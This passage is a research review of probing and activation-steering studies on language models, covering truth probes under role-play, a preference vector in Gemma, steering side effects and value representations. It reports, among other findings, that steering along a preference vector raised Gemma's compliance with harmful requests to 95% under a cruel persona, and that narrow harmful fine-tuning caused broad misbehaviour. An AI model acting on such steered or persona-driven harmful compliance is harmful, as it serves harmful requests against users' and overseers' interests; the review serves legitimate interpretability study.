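Compliance with instructions was a large part of the problem. In one test, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the researchers score the answers "(13)" and "[11]". Only the false answer follows the instruction. All but one of the published probes had AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39, so they usually ranked the false answer as truer. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on data that included cases where the instructions demand a false answer. It reached an AUROC of 0.976 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

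The new probe also stayed above 0.90 in Gemma 3 27B, the model in which Lampinen and colleagues saw reversals. So a short character prompt doesn't necessarily reverse every truth direction in that model. Lampinen and colleagues' longer conversations or more contestable topics may explain the difference, since von Klinski and colleagues tested only single questions with clear answers.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, also found that truth probes can be fairly stable under role-play. They had models play historical figures such as Darwin and used the probes to score claims that people of the time believed but are now known to be false, such as that light travels through an aether. On a scale where 0 is the model's average score for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones, fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on a character's answers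 raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05. When challenged on whether it was sure, the fine-tuned model defended the claims just 14% of the time.

Deeper training had more effect. Open Character Training, which trains a written description of a character into the model, raised the scores by 0.12, and the model defended the claims 62% of the time. The largest shift, 0.28, came from emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave broadly. In that case, the scores changed most for claims that denied or endorsed historical atrocities.

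Von Klinski and colleagues point out that the statements in this study appeared in the user's message, so it is unclear whether the model would have made them itself. However, Sturgeon and colleagues report that placing the statements in the model's own turn did not significantly change their results. Together, the three studies suggest that two models can play the same character equally fluently while their truth readings differ, depending on how each came to play it.

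### A preference vector in Gemma

Gilg and colleagues offer the strongest evidence that personas share a representation of value. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026), they gave Gemma 3 27B two tasks at a time and let it complete whichever it chose. The tasks included real chat requests, competition maths and harmful requests. From many such choices, they fitted a score μ for each task so that

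P(choose A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A lead of 1 gives task A an 84% chance, and equal scores give 50%. These scores summarise enacted decisions, since the model has to carry out the task it picks.

The probe predicts a task's score, μ, from the activation at the token that closes the user's message. Each prompt contains only one task, so the probe cannot succeed by detecting which of two options the model is about to name. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with the scores at about 0.87.

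A probe could predict Gemma's preference scores by recognising topics, because Gemma likes maths and dislikes harmful requests. Gilg and colleagues therefore trained a text-encoder baseline on the same scores. The probe on Gemma's own activations predicted the scores better, and its advantage grew when a whole topic was missing from the training data.

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier post from the same project, reported correlations on unseen topics of 0.82 for Gemma and 0.35 for an encoder. A reader objected that this encoder, with 22 million parameters, was too weak for a fair comparison. A much larger encoder did almost as well as activations from the base version of Gemma, which had no assistant training (0.63). Much of the signal is therefore in the text, though not all of it. The later paper uses the larger encoder.

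Better evidence comes from keeping the task fixed and changing what the model prefers. In one experiment, the prompt contained a ten-sentence biography in which one sentence determined whether the character loved or loathed something, such as TED talks on AI. In 36 of 40 comparisons between the two versions, the related task had the largest rise in probe score among 50 tasks. The probe also tracked conflicting preferences, as when a character who loved maths but hated cheese was given a maths problem about cheese.

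Steering had an unusually strong effect. At layer 23, Gilg and colleagues added the vector to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. Over 150 pairs, the probability of choosing a given task rose from about 0.01 to 0.99 as the steering strength went from negative to positive, while a random direction had no effect. They picked the maximum strength after looking at these pairs, but that could hardly explain an effect this large. Steering only one of the two tasks moved the probability by about 0.50.

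Removing the direction, however, left 98 to 99% of choices unchanged, even at layer 23. Adding the vector is thus enough to determine a choice, but Gemma doesn't need this direction to choose. Gilg and colleagues think other directions carry enough of the same information. Oddly, removing a random direction changed more choices, as many as 25%. Perhaps random directions overlap with some large component that all activations share, while the preference vector mostly doesn't.

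On Qwen 3.5 122B, a probe predicted preferences even better (0.946), but steering moved the choice probability by only about 0.06 in a pilot with ten pairs of tasks. Making the steering up to 40 times stronger didn't increase the effect much.

### The same probe under an evil persona

Gilg and colleagues next gave Gemma six personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty and despises constructive work. They measured each persona's preferences and applied the probe they had trained on the default Assistant. Kross's preferences correlated with the Assistant's at −0.15, so a probe that only repeated the Assistant's preferences would have correlated with Kross's at about −0.15. The probe's predictions correlated with Kross's preferences at +0.24. The same vector also steered choices under every persona.

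A correlation of 0.24 is modest, accounting for about 6% of the variance. But there is evidence beyond Kross. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on each persona, and in all 42 combinations of training and target persona, the probe beat the correlation between the two personas' preferences.

The probes also retained much from the persona they were trained on. In the 30 combinations without the Assistant, predictions correlated at 0.67 with the training persona's preferences and at only 0.43 with those of the persona being tested. Each probe therefore seems to combine what the active persona prefers with features of the tasks its training persona liked. Training on four personas instead of one, with the same number of tasks, raised the average transfer from 0.49 to 0.71. This is what we would expect if variety helps remove the influence of those task features, much as mixed trials did for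 Jayabahu's truth probe.

In the earlier post, a sadist persona with the same name gave a correlation of −0.16, about what a probe would score if it ignored the persona. That experiment used the activation at a neighbouring token and layer and different task samples, and it is not clear which difference changed the sign. The positive result for Kross may therefore be sensitive to details of the setup.

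Probes did not transfer between the default Assistant and a sadist persona that the researchers fine-tuned into Qwen 3.5 122B, with correlations of −0.10 in one direction and +0.05 in the other. The cause might be the fine-tuning or the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on the standard version did transfer to all eleven fine-tuned characters, and did so better than expected from the similarity of their preferences. Gilg and colleagues suggest that smaller models may represent several personas' preferences in a common space, while larger ones represent them separately.

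### Evaluation or compliance

A further experiment compared probe scores for harmful and benign material. At the end of an assistant turn whose text the researchers had supplied, harmful items scored far below benign ones under the default Assistant (a standardised difference of −4.52), but above them under Kross (+1.15). With the same persona prompts, the text encoder's difference shrank from −3.23 to −1.01 but stayed negative. Gilg and colleagues interpret the vector as representing how much the active persona favours something.

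This reversal for harm appeared only in Gemma and only at that position. The difference shrank towards zero but kept its sign at the end of the user's message in Gemma and at both positions in Qwen. Readings for true and false claims reversed more easily. In Gemma, at the end of the user's message, they went from +1.9 to −1.84 when the persona was a compulsive liar.

A vector for task preferences may also separate true from false because it partly reflects a more general kind of approval. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) found one axis in a Qwen model that lined up both with how positive a word is (a correlation of 0.96) and, almost perfectly, with whether a statement is true.

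Alternatively, the vector may control how far the model complies with its persona prompt. Some of the steering results fit this explanation well. Without steering, Gemma sometimes breaks character as Kross and explains that it is a harmless assistant. Moderate steering along the vector makes Gemma play the character and raises compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 95%, compared with 45% for the Assistant under the same steering. The failures that von Klinski and colleagues found in truth probes also show that a direction named after something else can easily capture compliance.

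Gilg and colleagues point out, against this reading, that steering can make Kross choose a helpful task over a harmful one if they apply the vector to the helpful task. If steering increased compliance with the persona prompt, Kross should have favoured the harmful task whichever one they steered. Steering also worked when the persona prompt was in an earlier message, with the probability still ranging from 0.10 to 0.90. The fine-tuned Llama characters had no persona prompt to comply with.

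Their argument from conflicting preferences is weaker. They say the probe must be reading how the model itself resolves the conflict, because no instruction specifies how to weigh a love of maths against a hatred of cheese. But both preferences come from the prompt, and a graded measure of how well a task fits the prompt would behave in much the same way.

A reader of the earlier post suggested that the vector might instead mark whatever the model is likely to write about next, which would explain why boosting a task makes any persona choose it. Gilg and colleagues accept that they haven't excluded every explanation of this kind, but one of their results counts against this one. In long prompts that hid an ethical problem, such as a tip about an unannounced acquisition, positive steering on the tokens that described the problem made the model less likely to mention it. If the vector marked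 likely topics, the model should have become more likely to mention the problem. Negative steering on an innocent version made the model invent ethical problems 49% of the time, compared with 2% for steering on a neutral passage.

Persona-relative evaluation therefore explains more of the evidence than either alternative, though the vector could still partly represent compliance. A version of von Klinski and colleagues' bracket test would help settle this. Researchers could instruct Kross to pick whichever task has the longer title, then check whether the probe's scores track his tastes or the instruction.

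### Shared machinery and fixed meaning

Two claims are easy to run together here. One is that a direction always means the same thing, such as "harmful". The other is that different personas use the same variable to make their choices. Suppose that d is +1 for a harmful task and −1 for a benign one, and that p is −1 for the Assistant and +1 for Kross. Both networks below compute a preference of p·d, so their choices are identical:

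| | Network with a fixed meaning | Network with a persona-relative meaning |
|---|---|---|
| What the direction stores | d, how harmful the task is | p·d, how much the active character favours the task |
| How a choice follows | The Assistant avoids high values; Kross seeks them | Every persona seeks high values |
| Reading for a harmful task | High under both | Low under the Assistant, high under Kross |
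| Effect of adding the vector to a task | The Assistant avoids it; Kross chooses it | Both choose it |

In the network where the variable has a fixed meaning, both personas use it, but steering it has opposite effects on their choices. A researcher who tested only steering might conclude that the personas have nothing in common. In the persona-relative network, steering has the same effect on every persona's choices, but a probe labelled "harmless" under the Assistant would be wrong about Kross.

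Gemma's results look more like the persona-relative network, with some fixed content mixed in. Steering with the same vector can still produce very different text for different personas. On questions that invited self-reflection, it raised an automatic judge's rating of how evil Kross sounded from 3.14 to 4.9. The Assistant's rating stayed at about 1, the bottom of the scale, although its replies changed in other ways. Testing the vector only on the Assistant would therefore not reveal its effect on Kross.

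Lampinen and colleagues' factuality results could be a similar case. If the direction represents "true according to the current character", its readings should reverse when the character changes, even if the model uses the direction in the same way. Their data can't confirm this because they didn't test how later layers use the direction.

### Ratings and choices

The earlier post also tested steering on stated preferences by asking Gemma to rate single tasks. Steering along the vector moved the ratings from mostly "bad" to between "neutral" and "good", with a clear effect in two of the three answer formats. Its effect on choices was much smaller than in the later paper. Even for pairs where Gemma had no firm preference, steering moved the choice probability by only about 17 percentage points, compared with −0.8 for random directions. This is probably partly because the post's direction came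 from layer 31, while the later paper found that steering worked best at layer 23 and faded in later layers.

When the researchers steered the task tokens, the model's choices changed but its ratings did not. Ratings changed only when they steered at the start of the model's turn or during its reply. Perhaps both kinds of answer draw on one evaluation, which the model moves from the task text to the end of the message before it responds. The later paper gives some support for this. When Gilg and colleagues replaced the activation at the token that closes the message with one from a run where the tasks were in the opposite order, Gemma's choice flipped in 57% of cases. But steering at the start of the reply might also raise ratings simply by making positive words more likely, and the post reports a random-direction control only for choices.

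In the later paper, steering also moved Gemma's reported willingness to do a task from 0 to 12 on a scale of 1 to 10. The vector therefore affects how Gemma describes itself, but both answers fall outside the scale, which suggests that steering disturbed more than a preference.

Neither study directly tests whether a model's sincere statements about its values share a cause with its decisions. Lampinen and colleagues asked about facts and the model's nature, and their model made no decisions. Gilg and colleagues concentrated on choices, and a rating that changes under steering doesn't reveal where the model's ordinary ratings come from. Persona prompts make the question harder, because they supply a common cause of their own. Kross's prompt says that constructive tasks disgust him. If he rated such tasks low and also avoided them, both could come straight from that sentence. (*Dual Mechanisms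 of Value Expression* separates values that a model expresses on instruction from those it expresses unprompted.)

The default Assistant has no such prompt, but its persona may still change between tasks. The questionnaire item "I see myself as someone who is cautious" addresses the Assistant, while the rules of a card game may bring out a persona closer to a gambler. A persona-relative variable would then read as cautious in the questionnaire and daring in the game, even if the model used the same variable in both. To rule this out, researchers could run both tasks under the same persona, as von Klinski and colleagues did with true and false answers, and repeat the comparison with several personas whose prompts don't mention caution.

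## Measurements of what else steering changes

Gilg and colleagues' steering pushed Gemma's willingness ratings past both ends of the scale, so it probably changed more than a preference. Such off-target effects are a nuisance for an engineer if making a model more cautious also makes it more long-winded. They are a more serious problem for a researcher testing whether statements and decisions share a value, because an off-target effect could shift both even if they don't.

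Suppose a vector changes a model's caution by c and its readiness to agree by g. For small changes,

change in rating = αc + βg

change in decision = γc + δg

If the questionnaire item is "I see myself as someone who is cautious" and the task asks "Do you want to stop here?", a more agreeable model gives the cautious answer to both. Then β and δ are both positive, and the two outputs shift together even when c is zero. Both shifts also grow with steering strength, so a smooth rise with strength can't tell the two explanations apart. Asking "Do you want another card?" instead would, because agreeing would then be the risky answer.

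A loss of coherence can also look like a change in a model's values. Suppose a model rates its caution 5 out of 5 and turns over 4 of the 32 cards. Strong steering then makes a quarter of its answers random, and random answers average 3 on the rating and 16 cards in the game. The mean rating falls to 4.5 and the mean number of cards rises to 7, so the model seems less cautious in both its self-rating and its play. Unlike a real change in caution, this shift would not reverse if the researcher steered the opposite way.

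### How far the effects of steering spread

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering one behaviour changes others. They built a difference-of-means vector for each of 67 behaviours, including empathy, initiative and strictness in refusing, in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. About 50 vectors per model reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. The researchers tested each of these at five strengths on 96 prompts, keeping the strength below the point where the text degenerated. A separate model, Gemma 4 31B, scored every reply for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

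Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or 22 to 33 side effects per vector. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest in Gemma 3 4B was 1.09 points, when steering towards clear explanations of policy made the model show more initiative.

About 64% of the variation in these effects followed a single pattern, in which replies became either more elaborate or more terse. The pattern remained after correcting for reply length, so the judge was not just giving longer replies higher scores. A vector that makes replies more elaborate will therefore change many scores at once. Roughly half of the significant effects came mostly from something other than elaboration, so many effects would remain after correcting for it.

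The behaviour being measured explained far more of the variance in effect size (34 to 49%) than the behaviour being steered did (5 to 15%). Some measures change almost regardless of which behaviour is steered. If caution ratings and card counts were both measures of this kind, a caution vector would change both, but so would many vectors unrelated to caution.

The most useful result for the question of sharing is that steering effects between two values can have opposite signs. Steering Gemma 3 4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26% had opposite signs. Ong and colleagues could retest 182 of these opposite-sign pairs, and 174 passed a stricter test.

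A single shared variable could not produce this pattern. Let behaviours A and B depend on one variable z, at rates a and b, and let their two vectors change z by c₁ and c₂:

| | Effect on A | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with A's vector | a·c₁ | b·c₁ |
| Steering with B's vector | a·c₂ | b·c₂ |

Each vector raises its own behaviour, so a·c₁ and b·c₂ are positive. This means b·c₁ and a·c₂ must both have the same sign as a·b. If their signs differ, at least one more variable is involved. A researcher could apply this test to values by building one vector from questionnaire answers and another from decisions, then measuring how each vector changes both the answers and the decisions. Matching signs would prove little, because correlated variables can also produce them.

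Ong and colleagues also tried to forecast side effects without steering. They estimated how a vector would change a later layer, then used probes to predict which behaviours that change would affect. Among the 10% of effects they predicted to be largest, they got the sign right 68 to 78% of the time, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. The cosine similarity between vectors predicted signs nearly as well (66 to 75%), but it explained at most 23% of the variance in the effects. These forecasts could help researchers list likely confounds before an experiment. However, the scores depend on the judge, and when one of the researchers rated samples blind, the ratings reached the planned level of agreement on only 4 of 15 behaviours.

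### Steering compared with prompting

A plain instruction can also change how a model behaves, so comparing steering with it helps show how much disturbance is avoidable. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using up to 500 concepts. A judge scored how clearly each reply expressed the concept, from 0 to 2. Eleven other measures covered fluency, relevance to the request, knowledge, language understanding, maths, instruction following, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, susceptibility to jailbreaks and needless refusals.

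No activation-steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting without doing more damage on average across the eleven measures. These are some of the results for the 2B model on English requests, with each method at the strength that gave the best overall balance:

| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction written by another model | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 |
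| Learned directions at every layer (A-PSR) | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.068 |
| Difference of means | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.260 |
| Linear probe weights | 0.108 | 0.115 | 0.117 |
| Difference of means, shuffled labels | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.004 |

A-PSR expresses the concepts more strongly than prompting does, but scores lower on relevance. The overall finding doesn't depend much on how the eleven measures are weighted. Yang and colleagues tried a million random weightings, and in more than 99.8% of them no other method beat prompting on both expression and side effects. The figure fell to 89% for the 2B model and 92% for the 9B model when a few measures received most of the weight. Their concepts came from a catalogue of features found in Gemma's activations, so the exact trade-off may differ for values.

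Steering with the difference of means, the usual way to build a value vector, reduced relevance and fluency almost as much as it increased expression of the value. For most methods, stronger steering increased both the intended effect and the damage. A joint shift in statements and decisions is therefore hardest to interpret when it appears only under strong steering.

Some side effects were beneficial. On the 2B model, weak steering with some vectors improved scores on a knowledge test, and reversing those vectors removed the gain or turned it into a loss. General disturbance would have lowered the scores in both directions, so these vectors seem to have affected something specific.

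Side effects also changed with the type of prompt. When the requests were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, steering with the difference of means produced the concepts as strongly as before (0.309), but the loss of fluency more than doubled, to 0.578. A caution vector that seems harmless on questionnaire items may therefore have worse side effects in a card game.

### What a random direction controls for

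Researchers usually steer with a random vector as a control, to check whether any disturbance to the model would have the same effect. In a small check by Ong and colleagues, random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the normal strength. But a study of storytelling shows that a random vector isn't always neutral.

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had OLMo 3.1 32B write long stories. They trained a probe to predict whether the next event would be a social one, meaning a change in the relations between characters, and steered along the probe's direction throughout each story. They also steered along one random direction of the same length, at right angles to the first. The table gives the change in the share of social events, in percentage points, over 100 stories per condition:

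| Strength | Towards social events | Away from social events | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | +17.1 | −24.4 | −6.6 |
| 32 | +26.1 | −32.7 | −7.8 |

Steering with the random direction lowered the share by about a quarter as much as steering away from social events with the probe direction. Without this control, Jung and colleagues would have attributed the whole drop to their probe direction. The evidence for the probe direction is still good, because steering toward social events with it raised the share, which the random direction did not do.

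Steering towards social events with the probe direction also reduced the shares of other event types, so the direction was not selective. At the higher strength, the share of events involving a change in a character's thoughts or feelings fell by 16.1 points, and the share involving a change to the physical world fell by 24.5 points. An event could have several labels, so an increase in one type did not have to reduce the others. Seven of the 100 stories contained no recognisable event.

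Jung and colleagues point out that a single random direction is a limited control. It can't show whether any push of that size makes stories less social or whether this particular vector happened to do so. Steering with many random directions, both adding and subtracting each one, would help distinguish these explanations and show how unusual the chosen vector's effect is. If n random vectors all have a smaller effect than the chosen one, the smallest p-value a researcher can claim is 1/(n + 1), which is 0.5 with one random vector, 0.05 with 19 and 0.01 with 99.

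Matching the length may not match the disturbance. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, measure the damage from moving an activation h to a new value x as

damage = (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h)

where Σ records how strongly activations on ordinary text extend along each direction. A push along a heavily used direction counts for more than an equally long push along an idle one. On Qwen2.5 14B, accuracy fell as this measure rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9 on six benchmarks.

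To see how this affects a random control, suppose there are 4,096 independent coordinates, ten with a mean square of 400 and the rest with a mean square of 1. A push of length 1 within the first ten causes damage of 400. A random push of the same length spreads over all the coordinates and causes average damage of (10 × 400 + 4,086)/4,096, or about 2, which is roughly 200 times less. Real steering vectors probably fall between these cases, but since they come from differences between activations, they are likely to favour the directions with large mean squares.

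One remedy is to scale the random vectors until they cause equal side effects, as Sadeghi and Becker did when comparing probe and steering directions. Another is to compute a control vector from shuffled labels, as Yang and colleagues did in their comparison. Shuffling removes the concept, but the vector is still a difference between averages of real activations, so it tends to point in directions along which activations vary most. Such vectors are usually short, because the two shuffled groups have similar means, so they need rescaling for a fair comparison.

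Even a large set of well-matched random vectors can't rule out a meaningful confound. If a caution vector also makes the model agree more, it will shift both the rating and the decision more than any random vector does, because random vectors rarely make a model agree more. Researchers can test for this by steering with vectors for the rival explanations, such as agreement, long replies, a preference for option A or, in gambling tasks, large quantities. If the agreement vector shifts both outputs as much as the caution vector does, the joint shift is not evidence of a shared representation of caution.

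### When moral value leaks into other judgments

Some of these confounds are themselves evaluations. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) asked whether models distinguish moral, grammatical and economic value. They wrote 17 sentences about good and bad deeds and made four versions of each, with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated across the 68 sentences (a correlation of 0.05). The correlation was 0.46 in Qwen2.5 7B and 0.40 in Gemma 3 27B.

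The models' moral ratings were close to people's regardless of grammar, but their grammar ratings were lower for sentences about bad deeds. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B rated the grammar of "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" at −3.77, though the sentence contains no error. It rated the grammar of a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages at 9.29. The effect appeared mostly in open-weight models. The correlation in Qwen was still 0.40 after Cho and colleagues matched the sentences for how predictable they were to the model, so unlikely text does not fully explain the effect.

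Price judgments were also affected, including in some closed models. The researchers added an irrelevant object, such as a watch, to each sentence and asked for the object's economic value. Qwen2.5 7B's answers correlated at 0.73 with its moral ratings and only 0.24 with the objects' actual prices.

The same overlap appeared in the activations. At one layer of Qwen2.5 7B, the sentences' positions along a morality vector and a grammar vector correlated at 0.75. Cho and colleagues report that ablating the morality vector repaired the conflation, which suggests that the direction has a causal role in it. Their ablation is stronger than the usual kind. Removing the component once had no reliable effect on their validation tests, so they subtracted it twice:

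h becomes h − 2(h·v)v

This reverses the moral component instead of deleting it. The result therefore shows how the model judges grammar with an inverted moral signal, which may differ from how it would judge grammar with none.

If a vector built to represent honesty partly represents goodness in general, adding it could raise the model's rating of its own honesty and also make it choose the honest option, because both are good. The two outputs would then share a representation of general goodness rather than one of honesty. A researcher can look for this by checking whether the vector also raises ratings of generosity, courage and correct grammar.

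### The circle of values in steering vectors

Schwartz's theory predicts which values go together by arranging them in a circle, with compatible values such as benevolence and universalism close together and conflicting ones such as self-direction and conformity far apart. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested whether steering vectors have the same arrangement, using a refined list of 20 values.

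They assembled about 26,000 questions, each with one answer that expresses a value and one that is neutral towards it. For each value, they used seven methods to build vectors from 200 of these examples. Four methods start from the contrast between activations on the two answers. One of these is the ordinary difference of means, and another (SAS) contrasts features extracted by a second network. The other three methods optimise a vector or a small update to the model so that the model favours the value-expressing answer, without requiring the vector to resemble any natural difference in activations.

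For each method, the researchers subtracted the average of the 20 vectors from each one and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair. The theory's prediction for two values k steps apart on the circle is

predicted similarity = cos(18° × k)

This gives 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites. The table compares the rank correlation between predicted and measured similarities with how much steering raised the share of value-expressing answers, in percentage points:

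| Method | Match to circle, Qwen3.5 9B | Steering gain | Match to circle, Llama 3.1 8B | Steering gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS (contrast) | 0.51 | 10.0 | 0.42 | 19.9 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 11.7 | 0.50 | 17.6 |
| SphericalSteer (contrast) | 0.40 | 9.4 | 0.49 | 17.6 |
| ODESteer (contrast) | 0.27 | 9.7 | 0.31 | 6.6 |
| BiPO (optimised) | 0.12 | 8.9 | 0.11 | 6.3 |
| OPT (optimised) | 0.11 | 9.6 | −0.05 | 6.0 |
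| COLD-Steer (optimised) | 0.03 | 5.5 | −0.04 | 7.5 |
| No steering, raw activations | 0.22 | – | 0.24 | – |

On Qwen, OPT steered about as well as most of the contrast methods, although its vectors showed almost no sign of the circle. This is good evidence that a vector can control value-laden answers without reflecting how values relate to one another. On Llama, however, three of the contrast methods steered more than twice as effectively as any optimised method.

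The match to the circle grew with model size. For the difference of means, it rose from 0.25 to 0.46 between the smallest and largest Qwen3.5 models tested. It fell to 0.24 in the instruction-tuned version of the 9B model, which is closer to what people use. The p-values for the best results are very small, below 10⁻¹³ for SAS on Qwen, but their calculation assumes that the 190 pairs are independent, and all the pairs come from the same 20 vectors. Shuffling the names of the values and recalculating the match would give a fairer test.

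The circle could come from the texts rather than from the model's values. Most of the questions came from a collection of arguments that people had labelled with values, often several per argument. Arguments about personal and societal security are likely to share topics and vocabulary, so averages over them will be similar in any system that represents what a text is about. An optimised vector only has to make the right answer more likely, so it need not have those similarities. The two groups of methods would therefore show the same contrast if the circle came from the texts.

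When Abootorabi and colleagues used fresh examples, the match for the difference of means was 0.44 in Qwen and 0.53 in Llama, so the result doesn't depend on the original sample. After another model paraphrased every question and answer, the match was 0.46 in Qwen and 0.49 in Llama, which makes particular wordings an unlikely cause. Paraphrasing keeps the topic, however, so this check doesn't rule out topic as a cause.

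They also favoured arguments with only one value label, so that about half the arguments had just one. The match fell to 0.32 in Qwen and 0.43 in Llama. Overlapping labels may account for part of the original figures, though the selection also changed the mix of arguments. A further test used moral foundations, another theory of moral values, and included only Reddit comments with a single agreed label. Vectors from the same family of foundations were again more alike than vectors from different families, by about 0.10 for the difference of means in both models. Using single labels rules out label overlap as the explanation, but shared topics could still explain the result.

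None of these checks includes a text-encoder baseline, which would show how much of the circle the texts alone could produce. Researchers could also write arguments for all 20 values about the same few topics, such as school uniforms or road tolls, so that topic no longer correlates with value. If the circle still appeared, it would be much better evidence about the model.

### Side effects that a theory of values predicts

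In Schwartz's theory, a stronger commitment to benevolence should bring more universalism and less concern for power. A benevolence vector that has these effects is technically changing off-target values, but the effects suggest that it captures benevolence rather than some accident of the prompts. Abootorabi and colleagues tested this by steering towards each value and measuring the change in answers about the other 19. After adjusting for how strongly each vector steers and how easily each value shifts, they checked whether the effects declined steadily from neighbouring values to opposite ones. On Qwen, this ordering scored 0.33 to 0.83 for the contrast methods and 0.08 to 0.20 for the optimised ones, where 1 is a perfect ordering.

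All of these effects were on choices between two written answers. The choices are related to each other as the theory predicts, but the results don't compare what a model says about itself with what it does in a task. To make that comparison, a researcher could steer towards benevolence and record the changes in self-ratings on all 20 values and in decisions that involve those values. Two matching profiles of 20 numbers would be harder to explain in other ways than an increase in one rating and one decision, because there is no obvious reason why a tendency to agree or to write at length would produce changes that follow the circle in both.

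Matching profiles would still fit the correlated-variables account, because a model could have learned the circle of values twice from human writing, once from how people describe themselves and once from how they act. Predicted side effects also make it harder to tell which value is shared. If a benevolence vector also raises universalism, a more generous decision may come from either value. The effect on benevolence therefore needs to be clearly larger than the effects on neighbouring values in both outputs.

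Steering effects that the theory doesn't predict, such as changes in grammar ratings, fluency or the choice of option A, could make statements and decisions shift together even if they share no underlying value. These effects don't rule out a shared value, because a vector may combine one with several unrelated tendencies. Researchers can test this by finding which of these tendencies the vector changes in the questionnaire and in the task, removing them from the vector as far as possible, and checking whether statements and decisions still shift together.

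## Steering experiments that compare what a model says with what it does

Few steering studies measure both how a model describes itself and what it chooses. Gilg and colleagues' preference vector changed both Gemma's choices and its ratings, but Gemma was rating tasks, not its own character. Kocielnik and colleagues compared self-description with choice for risk-taking, adding the same vector at the same strength while a model answered a questionnaire and while it played a game. The questionnaire and the game took place in separate conversations, so neither could prime the model's responses in the other.

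### Nine risk vectors from four sources

The study covers four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Ministral families. Each model played the Columbia Card Task and the Balloon Analogue Risk Task. In the balloon task, every pump earns money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point and the player loses the winnings. In both games, the model said in advance how far it would go.

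One of the two questionnaires, the BFI-44, measures five broad personality traits without mentioning risk. Kocielnik and colleagues scored the answers against the profile of human risk-takers, who tend to be extraverted and open and to score low on neuroticism, agreeableness and conscientiousness. The other, DOSPERT, has respondents rate how likely they would be to do 30 risky things, such as betting a day's income at the horse races.

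The nine methods for building a vector fall into four families:

| Family | Methods | Contrast behind the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 2 | Orders or intentions to take risks in the game, against orders or intentions to avoid them |
| Own choices | 2 | Rounds in which the model would go far, against rounds in which it would stop early |
| Risk dispositions | 3 | Daring people or characters, against cautious ones, with no mention of the game |
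| Big Five profiles | 2 | Personality descriptions typical of risk-takers, against their opposites, with no mention of risk |

Instead of sampling answers, the researchers read the probability the model gave to each possible answer and computed log-odds, for example

card score = log P(more than 16 cards) − log P(16 cards or fewer)

Log-odds have no upper limit, which avoids the saturation that may explain why steering left abstract judgments unchanged in BACH-V.

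For each vector, the researchers steered towards risk and away from it and took the difference between the two scores. They did the same with eight random directions in each model, and expressed the result as

effect = difference for the vector / standard deviation of the differences for random directions

They counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 of these units from the random average in the intended direction. Each figure is an average over 20 variations in the persona, the steered layers and how the vector was built.

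### Trait descriptions changed self-reports but not play

In the table, a case is one method applied to one model and measured on one game or one questionnaire.

| Family | Games: cases with an effect | Games: median effect | Questionnaires: cases with an effect | Questionnaires: median effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 24 of 32 | 6.9 on BFI-44, 33.4 on DOSPERT |
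| Own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | No reliable effect | 1.8 |
| Risk dispositions and Big Five profiles | 0 of 40 | 0.7 and 0.4 | 31 of 40 | 6.6 and 8.9 |

Vectors built from descriptions of risk-takers usually made the models describe themselves as bigger risk-takers, but never made them play more boldly by this standard. Vectors built from the models' own choices made them play more boldly without making them describe themselves as bigger risk-takers. Their effect of 42.1 units is large compared with random steering, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the models' play changed completely. One such vector moved the card score by 0.85, which multiplies the odds of turning over more than half the deck by about 2.3.

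Stronger steering didn't close the gap. Kocielnik and colleagues raised the strength to eight times the main setting, but the average effect of the description vectors on play stayed within the random range. Some individual results fell outside that range, though not always in the expected direction. For example, at twice the main strength, two risk-seeking vectors made Qwen turn over fewer cards.

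Two of the four measures, the balloon task and DOSPERT, are weaker than the others. Models rarely answered the balloon prompt with a bare number, so this score uses only about 4% of the model's probability. On DOSPERT, dividing by the random spread made the four models less comparable, and the researchers say the pooled effects are the least secure. The main contrast doesn't depend on these two measures, because it also appears on the card game and the BFI-44.

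It is less clear what the description vectors changed in the questionnaires. One method had the models answer everyday questions as a bold or a cautious character and averaged the activations over their replies. The bold characters wrote about being spontaneous and unplanned, yet steering towards boldness raised self-reported conscientiousness along with every other trait. This looks more like a general tendency to claim traits than a belief about risk. A control vector for agreeing with the BFI-44's items changed scores on that questionnaire more than any risk vector did.

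Kocielnik and colleagues also tested the seven methods whose vectors are derived from text by putting that text in the system prompt instead. The methods kept roughly the same order, from those that mostly affected play to those that mostly affected self-report (a rank correlation of 0.62). For the trait descriptions, play accounted for about 15% of the combined change in play and self-report. The researchers conclude that the gap between the two does not come from steering too weakly.

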